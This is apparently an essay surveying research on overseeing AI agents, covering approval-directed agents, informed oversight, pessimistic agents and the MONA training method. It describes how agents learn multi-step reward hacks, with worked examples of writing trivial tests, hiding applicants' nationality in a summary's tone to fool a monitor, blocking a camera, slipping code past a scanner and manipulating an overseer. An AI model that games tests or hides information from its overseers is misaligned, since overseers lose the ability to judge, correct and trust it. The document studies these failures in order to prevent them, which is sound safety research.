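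Ryan Carey makes a similar point in a comment on Christiano's later essay. He accepts that roughly human behaviour may well be good enough if an agent samples its actions from a roughly human range, but argues that an agent that optimises is likely to end up at extremes that nobody foresaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents that do safety research. It predicts that optimisation will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that the agents' errors will look unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with colleagues less useful.

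Christiano's first answer was to have Hugh's approval guide Arthur's thinking as well as its actions, which he called internal approval-direction. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Hugh would not approve of a search for proposals that fool him, so Arthur would not carry one out and would have no reason to look for errors in Hugh's ratings.

One commenter objected that having Hugh judge Arthur's steps of thought only moves Hugh's errors down a level. The approach also helps only if Arthur does the searching. Training is itself a search for behaviour that scores highly, so it can produce behaviour that exploits a flaw in Hugh's judgment even if none of Arthur's thoughts looks like an attack. In 2014 Christiano doubted that this kind of search could produce approval-directed agents. He later changed his mind and made it a priority either to handle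 this case or to understand exactly what the obstacles were.

His second answer was that the overseer should be smarter than whatever generates the proposals and able to watch the agent think. A person could start by overseeing a weak system, then use that system's help to oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. In the example with traps, fewer actions would fool a better overseer. If only one action in ten million fooled Hugh, a search through 100,000 would find a trap about 1% of the time. Hugh therefore has to improve at least as fast as the search widens, even at judging unfamiliar actions, where he probably makes the most mistakes.

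### When the agent knows more

An overseer can be smarter than an agent and still lack information the agent has. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. Christiano's example is an agent whose task is to make original art. If the agent copies a picture the overseer has never seen, she will give the copy a high rating, even though she may be a much better judge of paintings than the agent.

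The Arbital article also states when this problem would not arise. Let U(y) be how good an action y really is for the overseer, and B(y) the rating she gives it. If B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, then from the agent's point of view, the action with the highest expected rating is also the best action. Efficient means roughly that the agent knows nothing it could use to predict the error in her rating. Hugh's rating for crossing the new bridge is not efficient. He rates it 0.999, but it is worth 0.99 given Arthur's information, so Arthur can predict that the rating is 0.009 too high.

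One attempted solution is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes so that she can use everything it knows. *Informed oversight* points out that she would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. She can easily read a list of the paintings the agent looked up, but if it absorbed a painting during training, there may be no lookup to find.

The overseer could instead reward the agent for explaining its actions. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers an agent that gets the overseer's rating plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is, and finds that this incentive fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer rates a copied painting 0.9 if she thinks it is original and 0.1 if she learns it was copied, and a full explanation adds a bonus of 0.5. The agent gets 0.9 for staying silent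 and 0.6 for explaining. A larger bonus would fix this case, but it would also push the agent towards actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version in which a model helps the overseer forecast. Developers train the model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the cameras have been tampered with, even though the footage it predicts shows happy humans. An overseer who relies on that footage has an accurate forecast of what the cameras will show but may be badly wrong about what will actually happen.

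### Approving because it worked before

In an online discussion with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action she doesn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent that can never take them will fall behind systems that can. He also doubted that people could sort actions this way, since almost any action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

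Later in the discussion, he said that an overseer sometimes expects an action to go well because similar actions went well in the past. He thought this reasoning was too important to leave out, but added that if overseers use it, the risks of rewarding results can appear even in approval-directed agents "with no hindsight".

An example from Wei Dai helps explain why. Suppose an agent defends a company's network, and the overseer uses an imperfect attack detector to judge how safe the network is. The agent tries many changes, and one happens to stop the detector from noticing attacks. The next month, the agent proposes a similar change. The overseer sees in the records that several quiet weeks followed the last one, so she rates the proposal highly. She rates it before seeing its effects, as the scheme requires, but she bases her rating on the measured results of an earlier action. Training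 on such ratings therefore still uses outcome feedback, delayed by one action, and will favour changes that stop the detector from noticing attacks.

Wei Dai pointed out that a person who managed the network alone could make the same mistake. But a person would try only a few changes and would often know why they worked, while a training process can try thousands and would reinforce whichever ones left the best-looking record. The overseer can make her ratings depend less on outcomes by asking how a change is supposed to work before she looks at how earlier changes turned out. She then gives up some useful evidence and has to rely more on her own foresight.

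Precedent also helps least with novel actions, because the overseer has to decide which past actions count as similar, and she cannot determine this from the records.

### Avoiding what has never happened

An overseer could refuse every action that has no close precedent. Christiano concedes in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that his agents are cautious only because they hand the problem to the human overseer, and that this does little to explain how a reasoner should act if its own reasoning may be flawed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds the caution into the agent instead.

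Their agent is a mathematical ideal that learns from rewards. It starts with a large collection of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward that could follow an action. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. A mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe, can choose an action for the agent.

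At each step, the agent takes its most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief. For each *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts. It then follows the policy for which this worst case is best:

chosen policy = argmax over policies π of (min over the selected models ν of V(π, ν)),

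where V(π, ν) is the expected future reward from following π if ν is true, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the agent assigns 90% of its belief to a model in which a new bridge holds, 6% to one in which it falls, and the rest to many others. With β = 0.85 it considers only the first model and drives across. With β = 0.95 it considers the first two, so the worst case for crossing is a collapse, and it takes the detour. Unlike Hugh's ratings, this agent does not weigh a collapse by its probability once it considers the model that predicts one.

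To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, in proportion to its belief in them. It defers if the mentor's expected reward exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever that estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The event could be any catastrophe, including one that the designers cannot describe and would not recognise at once. The proof uses an imaginary world-model that matches the true one until the event occurs, and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so no amount of experience can make the agent favour the true model over the imaginary one. If β is high enough, the imaginary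 model stays among those the agent considers, and any policy that would immediately cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose a policy with a better worst case if there is one, and otherwise it will ask the mentor.

The same ambiguity makes past records a poor guide for overseers, and Cohen and Hutter treat it as a reason for the agent not to act.

The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the gloomy model. If that prior is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. An agent that cautious would take seriously many far-fetched ways for harmless actions to end badly. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could choose all the actions for a long initial period, which would raise the probabilities of both the true model and its gloomy copy.

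The result also depends on several assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models. A computer must be able to work out from the full history whether the event has occurred, within the time and memory limits on those models. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so that a reward of zero is worse than any the agent will actually receive. Finally, the mentor must not cause the event, because the theorem does not cover the mentor's actions.

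Under these conditions, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would exploit any pattern it was 99% sure was real, and they tentatively suspect that humans miss such patterns very often.

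The agent has serious drawbacks, though. Nobody could compute its choices except with a very simple set of models, and Cohen and Hutter leave practical approximations to future work. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. And because it does not explore on its own, it avoids unprecedented events whether they are beneficial or harmful, so it would be a poor source of the surprising strategies that make people want advanced AI.

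The agent still sends many unfamiliar situations to a human mentor, but she chooses an action herself, whereas Hugh has to judge the actions Arthur is considering. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if people can trust her never to stumble into it because it is so complex. For example, an engineer who could not tell whether an elaborate plan for rerouting payments was safe would also be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. Having the mentor choose the action protects more against strange plans than against strange circumstances, in which her ordinary habits might cause harm.

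*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops the approach with an agent that learns to expect high rewards and then avoids novel situations in which it cannot rule out low ones. The paper proves a similar result, that only a mentor can trigger a simple event that has never happened.

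## Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

Christiano's approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Farquhar and colleagues turn a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and state exactly what the training maximises. They intend MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, even when the overseer would not recognise it. This kind of reward hacking needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a camera and then collect a reward that the camera would have shown to be undeserved.

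### Two objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a and gets a reward r(s, a). Call the present step 0 and the last step of the task T. Ordinary RL trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀ r(s_T, a_T)].

E means the expected value of the part in brackets, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it.

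MONA drops the part in brackets and adds a rating. It trains the agent to maximise only

r_I(s₀, a₀) + r_A(s₀, a₀),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. *Myopic optimization* means training in which an action gets credit only for its own immediate reward, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Without r_A, such training would not encourage the agent to prepare for later steps, so the overseer has to supply the foresight. The agent can still carry out a plan that takes weeks, as long as the overseer sees the point of each step.

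An overseer can give a single score that covers both terms, but she must not base it on what the action led to. Rating every step is not enough by itself, because many developers who use process-based supervision then train the agent to maximise the sum of the step ratings and the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this favours any process that looks good and leads to a high final score, including hacks that the rater fails to notice.

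### Easy tests and thorough tests

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rates the tests, and the reward for the program is the share of tests it passes. The agent can write easy tests, which its program will always pass, or thorough tests, of which it will pass 60%. The overseer rates the thorough tests slightly higher.

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
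|---|---|---|
| Rating for the tests | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the program | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total, which ordinary RL maximises | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| What MONA maximises when the agent chooses tests | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Ordinary RL produces an agent that writes easy tests, while MONA produces one that writes thorough tests. Discounting the later reward would change the ordinary RL result only if γ were below 0.25.

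To make ordinary RL favour thorough tests, the overseer would have to rate the easy tests below 0.5, a penalty of more than 0.4. She would probably do that only if she understood how much the easy tests helped the agent later. Under MONA, she only has to prefer the thorough tests, however slightly, and she can do that without suspecting a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with an agent that developers train to earn money. The agent discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code it sends. If the developers then use ordinary RL to penalize the agent when the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who rates steps in advance has no reason to prefer compressed code, so the agent would not learn this trick under MONA, even if the overseer had never thought about compression.

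But if the overseer overrates the easy tests by 0.15, giving them 0.95 because they look tidy, MONA favours them, just as ordinary RL does. The program then passes every test, so the later rewards don't reveal the mistake, and MONA would not use those rewards to correct the choice of tests anyway.

If she rates both sets of tests 0.9, training doesn't steer the agent toward either. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, raised this case with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, noting that easy tests are also the shortest to write, so an agent might produce them by default. Lindner replied that he doesn't expect exact ties, because even a judge who misses a lot will usually rate the good strategy somewhat higher. That is plausible for tests that check almost nothing, but it is less clear why it would hold for an unfamiliar action, where the overseer may have no idea which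 option looks worse.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues draw each method as a causal influence diagram, with arrows from the agent's decision to the things it affects, and from those to the rewards the agent is trained to maximize. The agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards. Intuitively, the agent could score higher if it could set that thing directly.

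The MONA paper proves that under ordinary RL, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the action's immediate result, every later state and every reward until the task ends. Under MONA, that incentive covers only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. In the example, the agent's choice of tests affects the program's score under both methods. But MONA ignores that score when training that choice, so the agent gains nothing by making its later job easier.

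The agent can still gain by influencing the rating. If it adds a note claiming that its easy tests cover every case, and the overseer believes it, training will reinforce adding such notes. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but acknowledge that this can make reward hacking within a single step more likely. However, the agent no longer has an incentive to influence the overseer over time. An agent that maintains a payment system would gain nothing by making modest, agreeable proposals throughout March so that the manager trusts it enough to approve a bad one in April.

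The theorem describes what training rewards, but an agent may still do something else. An overseer may approve the first half of a reward hack because it happens to look good, and the agent may later find the second half by chance. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because long schemes with good-looking results are hard to find by accident. An agent may also have acquired aims elsewhere in its training that lead it to pursue a hack nobody rewarded.

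### How good the results can be

MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the whole task if the overseer's approval always equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. Farquhar and colleagues present this as proof that short-sighted training can, in principle, produce the best long-term behaviour.

They also prove a result for an imperfect expert. Suppose a negotiator always opens with an offer that earns her company 5 on average, but when shown a different opening, she correctly judges that it would earn 7 if she took over from there. An agent that imitates her earns 5. An agent trained with MONA on her ratings uses the better opening and earns at least 7, and possibly more if it also improves on her later moves. More generally, if the approval equals what the expert would earn by carrying on after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from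 every starting point.

The theorem requires her ratings to be correct even for openings she would never choose, and these are the ones where the agent can improve on her. She knows from experience how her usual opening turns out, but to rate the other one she has to predict how well she would handle a conversation she has never had. If she thinks it would earn 7 when it would earn 3, the agent could do worse than an imitator.

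### From the overseer's own plan to a full replay

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ mainly in outcome dependence, or how much the rating draws on what the action leads to. Suppose the payments manager is rating the agent's proposal to send declined charges to a second processor within seconds.

The overseer could work out how she would complete the task herself, and rate the proposal by whether it would help her do that. The agent then learns only actions that fit plans she could carry out, which is one of the safest options and the most restrictive. If she wouldn't know how to use a burst of instant retries, she gives the proposal a low rating, even if the agent could use them well.

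The manager could instead predict how useful the proposal would be if the agent carried on afterwards. She would make this prediction without watching what the agent does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to produce and execute one. They constructed the ratings this way in their main experiments. The manager no longer needs a complete plan of her own, but she has to see why the action helps.

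To judge a wider range of actions, the overseer could consult better predictors, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, but she then has to worry about what those predictors are trying to do. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that summarises loan applications and then decides on each loan from its own summary. The agent must ignore nationality, even though nationality predicts the decision that earns the reward. If it hides the applicant's nationality in the wording of the summary, traders may notice and bet that the summary will score well. The overseer then sees a confident forecast and gives a high rating, unknowingly rewarding the hidden code.

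The manager could also finish the task herself after the agent's first step, either in an accurate simulator or for real, and base her rating of that step on how well she did. This rules out any hack that she is very unlikely to complete. But she might complete one by accident, and the agent has an incentive to steer her into doing so. Farquhar and colleagues saw this failure in an experiment with loan applications when a fixed model replaced the overseer.

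If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, most of the protection is lost. With a perfect simulator, the agent's incentives would be similar to those in ordinary RL. If the simulator leaves out some features of the world, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit them. For example, the agent cannot learn to mislead the banks' staff if the simulator does not include them.

In the extreme case, the manager lets the whole plan play out in the real world, adds up the rewards and uses the total as her rating. This is equivalent to ordinary RL, so the extra work brings no safety benefit.

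The safer methods rely most on the overseer to imagine an action's consequences, but she has the least experience to draw on when the action is novel. Basing her approval more on real outcomes gives her information she lacks, but also brings back some of the incentive to exploit her. Farquhar and colleagues leave finding the best balance in a realistic setting to future work.

### How much to rate at once

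MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the example with tests, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack requires no preparation in earlier steps, so myopic training would reward it too. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones if the steps are small enough to evaluate accurately.

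Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. That step might be quite long for a weak agent, but it might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short. Lindner told Filan that he would choose the largest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Developers would estimate this by working through possible attacks and testing how well their overseers judge steps of different lengths. For instance, they might let an agent work on a research problem for an hour and rate its approach, instead of waiting a day and rating the result.

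A shorter step limits what the agent can do before the next rating, but the manager can miss a problem that shows only in the total, as with the two hundred thousand refunds. Rating the whole batch lets the manager see the total, but the agent can then do more harm with one approval.

Developers can also let training look a few steps ahead. In *M-step myopia*, the agent maximises

E[r_I(s₀, a₀) + γ r_I(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴹ r_I(s_M, a_M) + r_A(s_M₊₁, a_M₊₁)],

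so it gets credit for real rewards up to M steps away, and the overseer's approval stands in for everything later. A larger M usually means a more capable agent and more opportunity for multi-step reward hacking. In the example with tests, a horizon of one further step would let the program's reward influence the choice of tests, and the easy tests would win again.

Discounting makes distant rewards count for less, whereas a fixed horizon gives rewards beyond it no direct influence. Those rewards can still affect the agent's first action indirectly, because the value of that action depends on how the agent will behave two steps later. Training shaped that later behaviour using rewards further on, including some beyond the first action's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues find the overall effect hard to predict, but think it is probably milder than that of optimising for the distant reward directly.

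Looking further ahead does not always improve results either. In a small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the highest possible total, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The short-sighted agent succeeds only because the best first step happens to be the best long-term choice too. Because of exceptions like this, the researchers cannot prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of reward hacks.

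### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, before the name MONA existed, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training would make agents much harder to train without clearly making them safer. One of his arguments uses the optimal action-value function, Q*(s, a), which is the reward an agent gets for an action plus all the reward it can collect afterwards if it acts as well as possible. If the overseer's rating equals Q*, a myopic agent chooses the action with the highest Q*, just as a perfectly trained ordinary RL agent does. In the example, Q* is 1.8 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so an overseer who used those numbers as ratings would train the myopic agent to write easy tests.

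The proof that MONA can produce optimal behaviour relies on the same fact, since the ideal approval plus the immediate reward equals Q*. If the reward is flawed, a perfect forecast of it has the same flaw.

Ngo also showed that the equivalence holds in the other direction. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward function that leads ordinary RL to the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

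where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With γ = 1, the reward for easy tests becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the reward for thorough tests becomes 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. When the program's reward is added back, the totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so ordinary RL now favours thorough tests. Short-sighted training is therefore not what makes the agent safe in principle. The safety comes from ratings that differ from a forecast of the flawed reward.

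Ngo's practical objection is that it is hard to judge an action before seeing its results. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary RL, the supervisor can wait until the reply shows whether the email worked, then give a high or low reward, and training passes the credit back to the email. A myopic agent's supervisor has to judge the email before any reply comes. Across a whole task, she has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to learn to use, so Ngo thought she might need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

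Ngo also doubted that judging early would protect the supervisor from manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her to reward the paragraph that leads to it. If she can't imagine that much detail, Ngo argued, she can't judge other detailed plans either, such as which bolts a rocket will need months from now.

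Filan put this argument to Lindner, who accepted that the manipulative strategy could be optimal under MONA. But he thought training was unlikely to find it, because training moves in small steps, each of which would have to earn a higher rating. Filan then imagined an agent that makes chemicals and happens to produce a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer foresees that she will feel good and approve of it later, so she approves of it now, and training favours stronger versions. Lindner gave no reason why this couldn't happen in that scenario, but he questioned how often an action that earns approval now would also set up a later hack.

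### Shah's replies

Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that forecasting is a serious handicap for the overseer if people can specify the reward correctly, that perfect approval can be converted into a perfect reward, and that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term. His main argument was that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the best way to score highly, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to do so. For example, a person rating the simulated boat that circled for power-ups would not have approved of each circle.

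On the difficulty of forecasting, he replied that someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. If the agent makes the prediction, people have to trust that it is aiming for what they want. He also saw no reason to turn approval into an equivalent reward, because the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and ordinary RL would make the agent work it out again.

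Shah suggested that overseers could watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. Ngo objected that this would reward every step of a successful manipulation, because the overseer would credit earlier actions for the later outcome, as ordinary RL does. Consistent with Ngo's objection, the MONA paper forbids ratings that depend on an action's observed consequences, so the manager must rate the email before she sees the reply.

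Another participant in the discussion defended approval by arguing that a dangerous plan would go ahead only if many separate ratings were wrong. If an overseer wrongly approves a dangerous step 5% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will approve every step of a four-step plan about six times in a million. Ngo answered that the ratings are not independent, since the overseer judges every step using the same expectations about what will happen. This matters most for novel actions. A manager who doesn't understand how banks detect fraud may misjudge all four steps for the same reason, and the chance of approving the plan is then close to 5%.

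Like Christiano, Shah was counting on an overseer more capable than the agent. He did not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour if the agent is more capable than its overseer.

### What the overseer does not know about the project

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, first wrote about the scheme under the name process-based supervision. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he accepts that it solves the narrow problem it addresses. An agent trained without it might do something slightly harmful that nobody notices, score better, and gradually learn to do it more boldly. The scheme prevents this because training never gives the agent credit for what its actions cause in the real world. The agent will still learn to make proposals look better than they are, perhaps by lying where the overseer can't check. Byrnes thinks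 this is much less bad than learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

He is not convinced that the resulting agent would be safe. To predict ratings, the agent has to predict future events, because the overseer's expectations partly track what will happen. The agent may come to pursue some of those future outcomes as goals in themselves. Doing so would usually earn good ratings in training, so training would not correct it. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might pursue those outcomes at the expense of its rating. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

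Byrnes is more confident that the method would make agents far less useful. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. This might be the right question, but the overseer has not spent months on the design and can't tell without learning a great deal about it. To train the agent well, she would have to pick this proposal out of thousands or even a million that look similar and achieve nothing. Byrnes suspects that an adequate review would require redoing much of the project.

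Proposals to gather information are even harder to rate. Byrnes imagines an agent that asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can judge whether she would be unsure, but the agent may already know the answer, or may be confused about something she finds obvious. Training would therefore favour purchases that seem likely to help an agent in that position, whether or not they would help this one.

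An action can thus be novel to the overseer because of work that only the agent has done. By the hundredth step, even an ordinary email may depend on facts she has never seen. She could follow the project from the start, or read the agent's notes before each rating, but the agent can also make those notes misleading.

Lindner is more hopeful. He told Filan that he often recognises a research proposal as a great idea he would not have had himself, so he expects an agent trained on such feedback to become much better at research than he is. This is good evidence that people can judge proposals in a field they know. It is weaker evidence about cases like the bolt email, because a research proposal includes an explanation of its purpose, while a small step in a long project may make sense only to someone who knows everything that came before. Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn roughly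 as human brains do, and warns that his objections may not apply to systems based on language models.

### Seeing the payoff but not how it comes about

An overseer can avoid approving a harmful action because she doesn't foresee its benefits. In his interview with Lindner, Filan described three cases in which an agent proposes a new company structure that will make large profits through some hidden wrongdoing. If the overseer doesn't foresee the profits, she has no reason to rate the proposal highly. If she foresees both the profits and the wrongdoing, she rejects it. But if she foresees only the profits, she approves it, and training teaches the agent to propose more structures like it.

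| What the overseer foresees | How she rates the bad plan |
|---|---|
| Neither the payoff nor how it comes about | No high rating |
| The payoff and how it comes about | Rejects it |
| Only the payoff | Approves it |

Better forecasting can therefore make oversight less safe. In the example with tests, an overseer who knows nothing about the next step rates the easy tests 0.8. If a colleague tells her that the easy tests will lead to a perfect score, but not why, she may raise her rating to 0.95.

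Lindner agreed with the three cases but thought the dangerous one was less likely than the others. An overseer would have to be very good at predicting the future and still not realise that the path to it was bad, and he found it hard to think of convincing examples. He accepted that a prediction market could produce such a case, since traders are paid to predict the result and don't have to report how it comes about.

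Filan gave another example, in which the agent sets up something that will pursue a target on its own, such as a computer program, a company or a person with instructions. The overseer can check that the target is sensible and expect the new system to meet it, but she can't foresee how. Lindner said that such an overseer is approving the outcome in advance, and that anyone designing the ratings has to avoid this, though he had no general method. A ban on creating such systems would be hard to enforce because, as Filan noted, even talking to a friend can get another person working toward a goal.

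The dangerous case may be more common than Lindner thinks. People expected Deep Blue to win without knowing how it would do so. Similarly, an overseer might approve an action because a capable agent they trust predicts a good result, or because similar actions have worked before. In either case, the overseer can predict the payoff fairly well from the agent's record without having to understand how the action produces it.

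Wei Dai suggested that the overseer give low ratings to whatever she doesn't understand. This would probably stop many of these plans, but also some good ones. Filan imagined an agent with an odd business plan that a simulator predicts will do very well. If the overseer marks it down because she can't see why it would work, the agent learns to propose plans she finds easier to follow, and the business may earn less.

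## Training experiments on good, poor and outcome-based foresight

Researchers can test how much an overseer's foresight matters by training similar agents on better and worse ratings and comparing what they learn. Farquhar and colleagues did this for MONA in three small environments, each with a multi-step reward hack. In all three, a language model or a calculation stood in for the human overseer. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how the quality of foresight affects training, but little about how much foresight people have.

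### Tests that are too easy

In the first environment, an agent reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, then writes a program to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

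Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Both training methods used these rewards. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, agents trained with ordinary RL typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, one agent tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the programs returned a constant. These agents earned high measured rewards, but their programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorts. MONA agents earned lower measured rewards than the ordinary RL agents but did better on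 the held-back tests.

After 300 to 400 steps, before the hacking was obvious, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but those trained with ordinary RL were writing narrower tests. One problem asked for a program to capitalize the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary RL agent tested single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Someone checking each test for correctness would have had no reason to prefer either set.

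The researchers gave the rating of the tests a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Under ordinary RL, moving from the worst rating to the best therefore added no more reward than passing one extra test out of ten. This made the hack easy to reinforce, and ordinary RL might have taken longer to learn it if the rating had counted for more.

Why the MONA agents avoided trivial tests is less obvious, since a trivial test can be valid and correct. David Lindner told Filan that the automated rater probably also gave higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. He thinks this is the main reason, but the team never tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers the rater a reasonable model of a person who finds ten copies of the same test odd without seeing what they are for.

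That seems fair for repeated tests, which would look odd to almost any programmer. But it means the result depended on the rater knowing roughly what good work looks like, and an overseer knows less about that when an action is novel.

Lindner said that MONA agents sometimes used the single-step hack of recognising each test and returning the expected answer, though agents trained with ordinary RL did so more often. The penalty for long code discouraged the hack.

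### Nationality hidden in a summary

In the second environment, the same model decides on loan applications from its own summaries. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality: accept if Welsh, reject if English. It matched the applicant's finances, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, only 70% of the time. A matching decision earned 1 and any other decision earned −1, so the best an agent could do without using nationality was

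0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Another copy of the model read each summary and deducted points for any reference to nationality. The researchers ran each training method five times.

Ordinary RL produced agents that scored above 0.4 and received almost no deductions, because they had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed her nationality to English and left everything else the same, the agent wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income".

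Across many applications, changing the nationality label greatly reduced the score of agents trained with ordinary RL, which confirmed that nationality was driving their decisions. The change made almost no difference to MONA agents, which scored about 0.4.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the deduction, so agents earned points for mentioning nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The rating therefore had little influence in this environment, and it gave the agent no information about which facts would help with the loan decision. MONA's success here is good evidence for short-sighted training, but it does little to show that the overseer's foresight helped.

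### A camera that the agent can block

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The task ends when a camera records a box going in, or after 50 moves. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn the reward twice.

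This environment is small enough for Farquhar and colleagues to calculate an agent's best moves exactly. They calculated the value of each position for an agent that pushes in one box, as intended, and used those values as the overseer's foresight. An agent that optimised one step at a time with this perfect foresight behaved as intended. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera.

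The researchers also trained neural networks on the task, ten with each method. Networks trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, and those trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. MONA might have worked only because the networks never came across the hack, so the researchers also used it to train a network that always blocked the camera. This removed the habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task.

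However, ordinary RL does not always find a hack that would earn more reward. In another environment, which the team left out of its main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try to collude, for instance by opening with a bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they could afford. But they still bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect their training set-up was the cause.

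### Adding noise to the overseer's foresight

To imitate a worse overseer, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the values in the camera environment, keeping their average at zero and varying their typical size. With more noise, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. A wasted move reduces the agent's total reward by only 0.01 or 0.02, so a little noise can make a pointless move look as good as a useful one. Looking further ahead lets the agent rely more on the real reward for delivering a box, but also makes blocking the camera more likely.

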